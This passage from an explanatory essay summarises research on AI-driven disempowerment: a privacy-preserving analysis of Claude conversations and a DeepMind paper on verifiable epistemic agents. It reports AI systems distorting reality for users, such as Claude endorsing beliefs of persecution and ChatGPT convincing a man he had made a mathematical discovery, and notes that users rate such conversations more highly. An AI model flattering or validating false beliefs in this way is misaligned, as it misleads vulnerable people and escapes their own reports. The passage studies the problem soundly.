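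In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in how people already use AI. They used a tool designed to protect users' privacy to analyse about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which Anthropic says came from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The vast majority of conversations showed no meaningful potential for disempowerment. The most common severe form was reality distortion, for example when Claude endorsed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. The potential for this appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. Some users had Claude write entire personal messages and appeared to send them unchanged.

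Severe potential for reality distortion is rare, but The Decoder reports that it would still appear in about 76,000 conversations a day. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Anthropic doesn't know why. The mix of users may have changed, or people may have become more comfortable raising sensitive subjects.

Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. This is worrying if we expect users to report the problem themselves, since people who like a misleading answer have little reason to complain or to ask a friend about it. By contrast, Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced he had made a mathematical discovery, kept asking for a reality check.

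The study measured potential harm within single conversations, so we can't tell how many users came to believe something false or whether someone later talked them out of it. It also provides very little evidence about the central claim of *Gradual Disempowerment*, because people could lose some independence in chats while governments remain just as responsive to voters, and institutions could stop needing people even if those people's conversations with AI are entirely helpful. To test the claim, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and its role in courts and lawmaking.

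### AI that people can check

AI developers could make some of these checks easier. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues consider AI systems that pursue knowledge on their own and change what people know, for example by running experiments or writing news reports. The researchers see large benefits, including teaching that adapts to each learner, but worry that human review of such systems could become obsolete.

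They propose that these systems should have to demonstrate competence, make falsifiable claims, and behave with intellectual virtue. They also call for technical systems that record where information came from, and for "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience.

Provenance would help most directly with the problem of common sources, because two doctors could see from a record attached to each answer that they had consulted the same app. Claims that others can test would help people outside the organisation, like Rudge, who have no access to the AI that made the claims.

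Neither measure would make people check, or accept what they find, as *Mata v. Avianca* showed. Kulveit and colleagues go further and suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions. But they expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because a company that can save money by leaving people out will look for ways around them.
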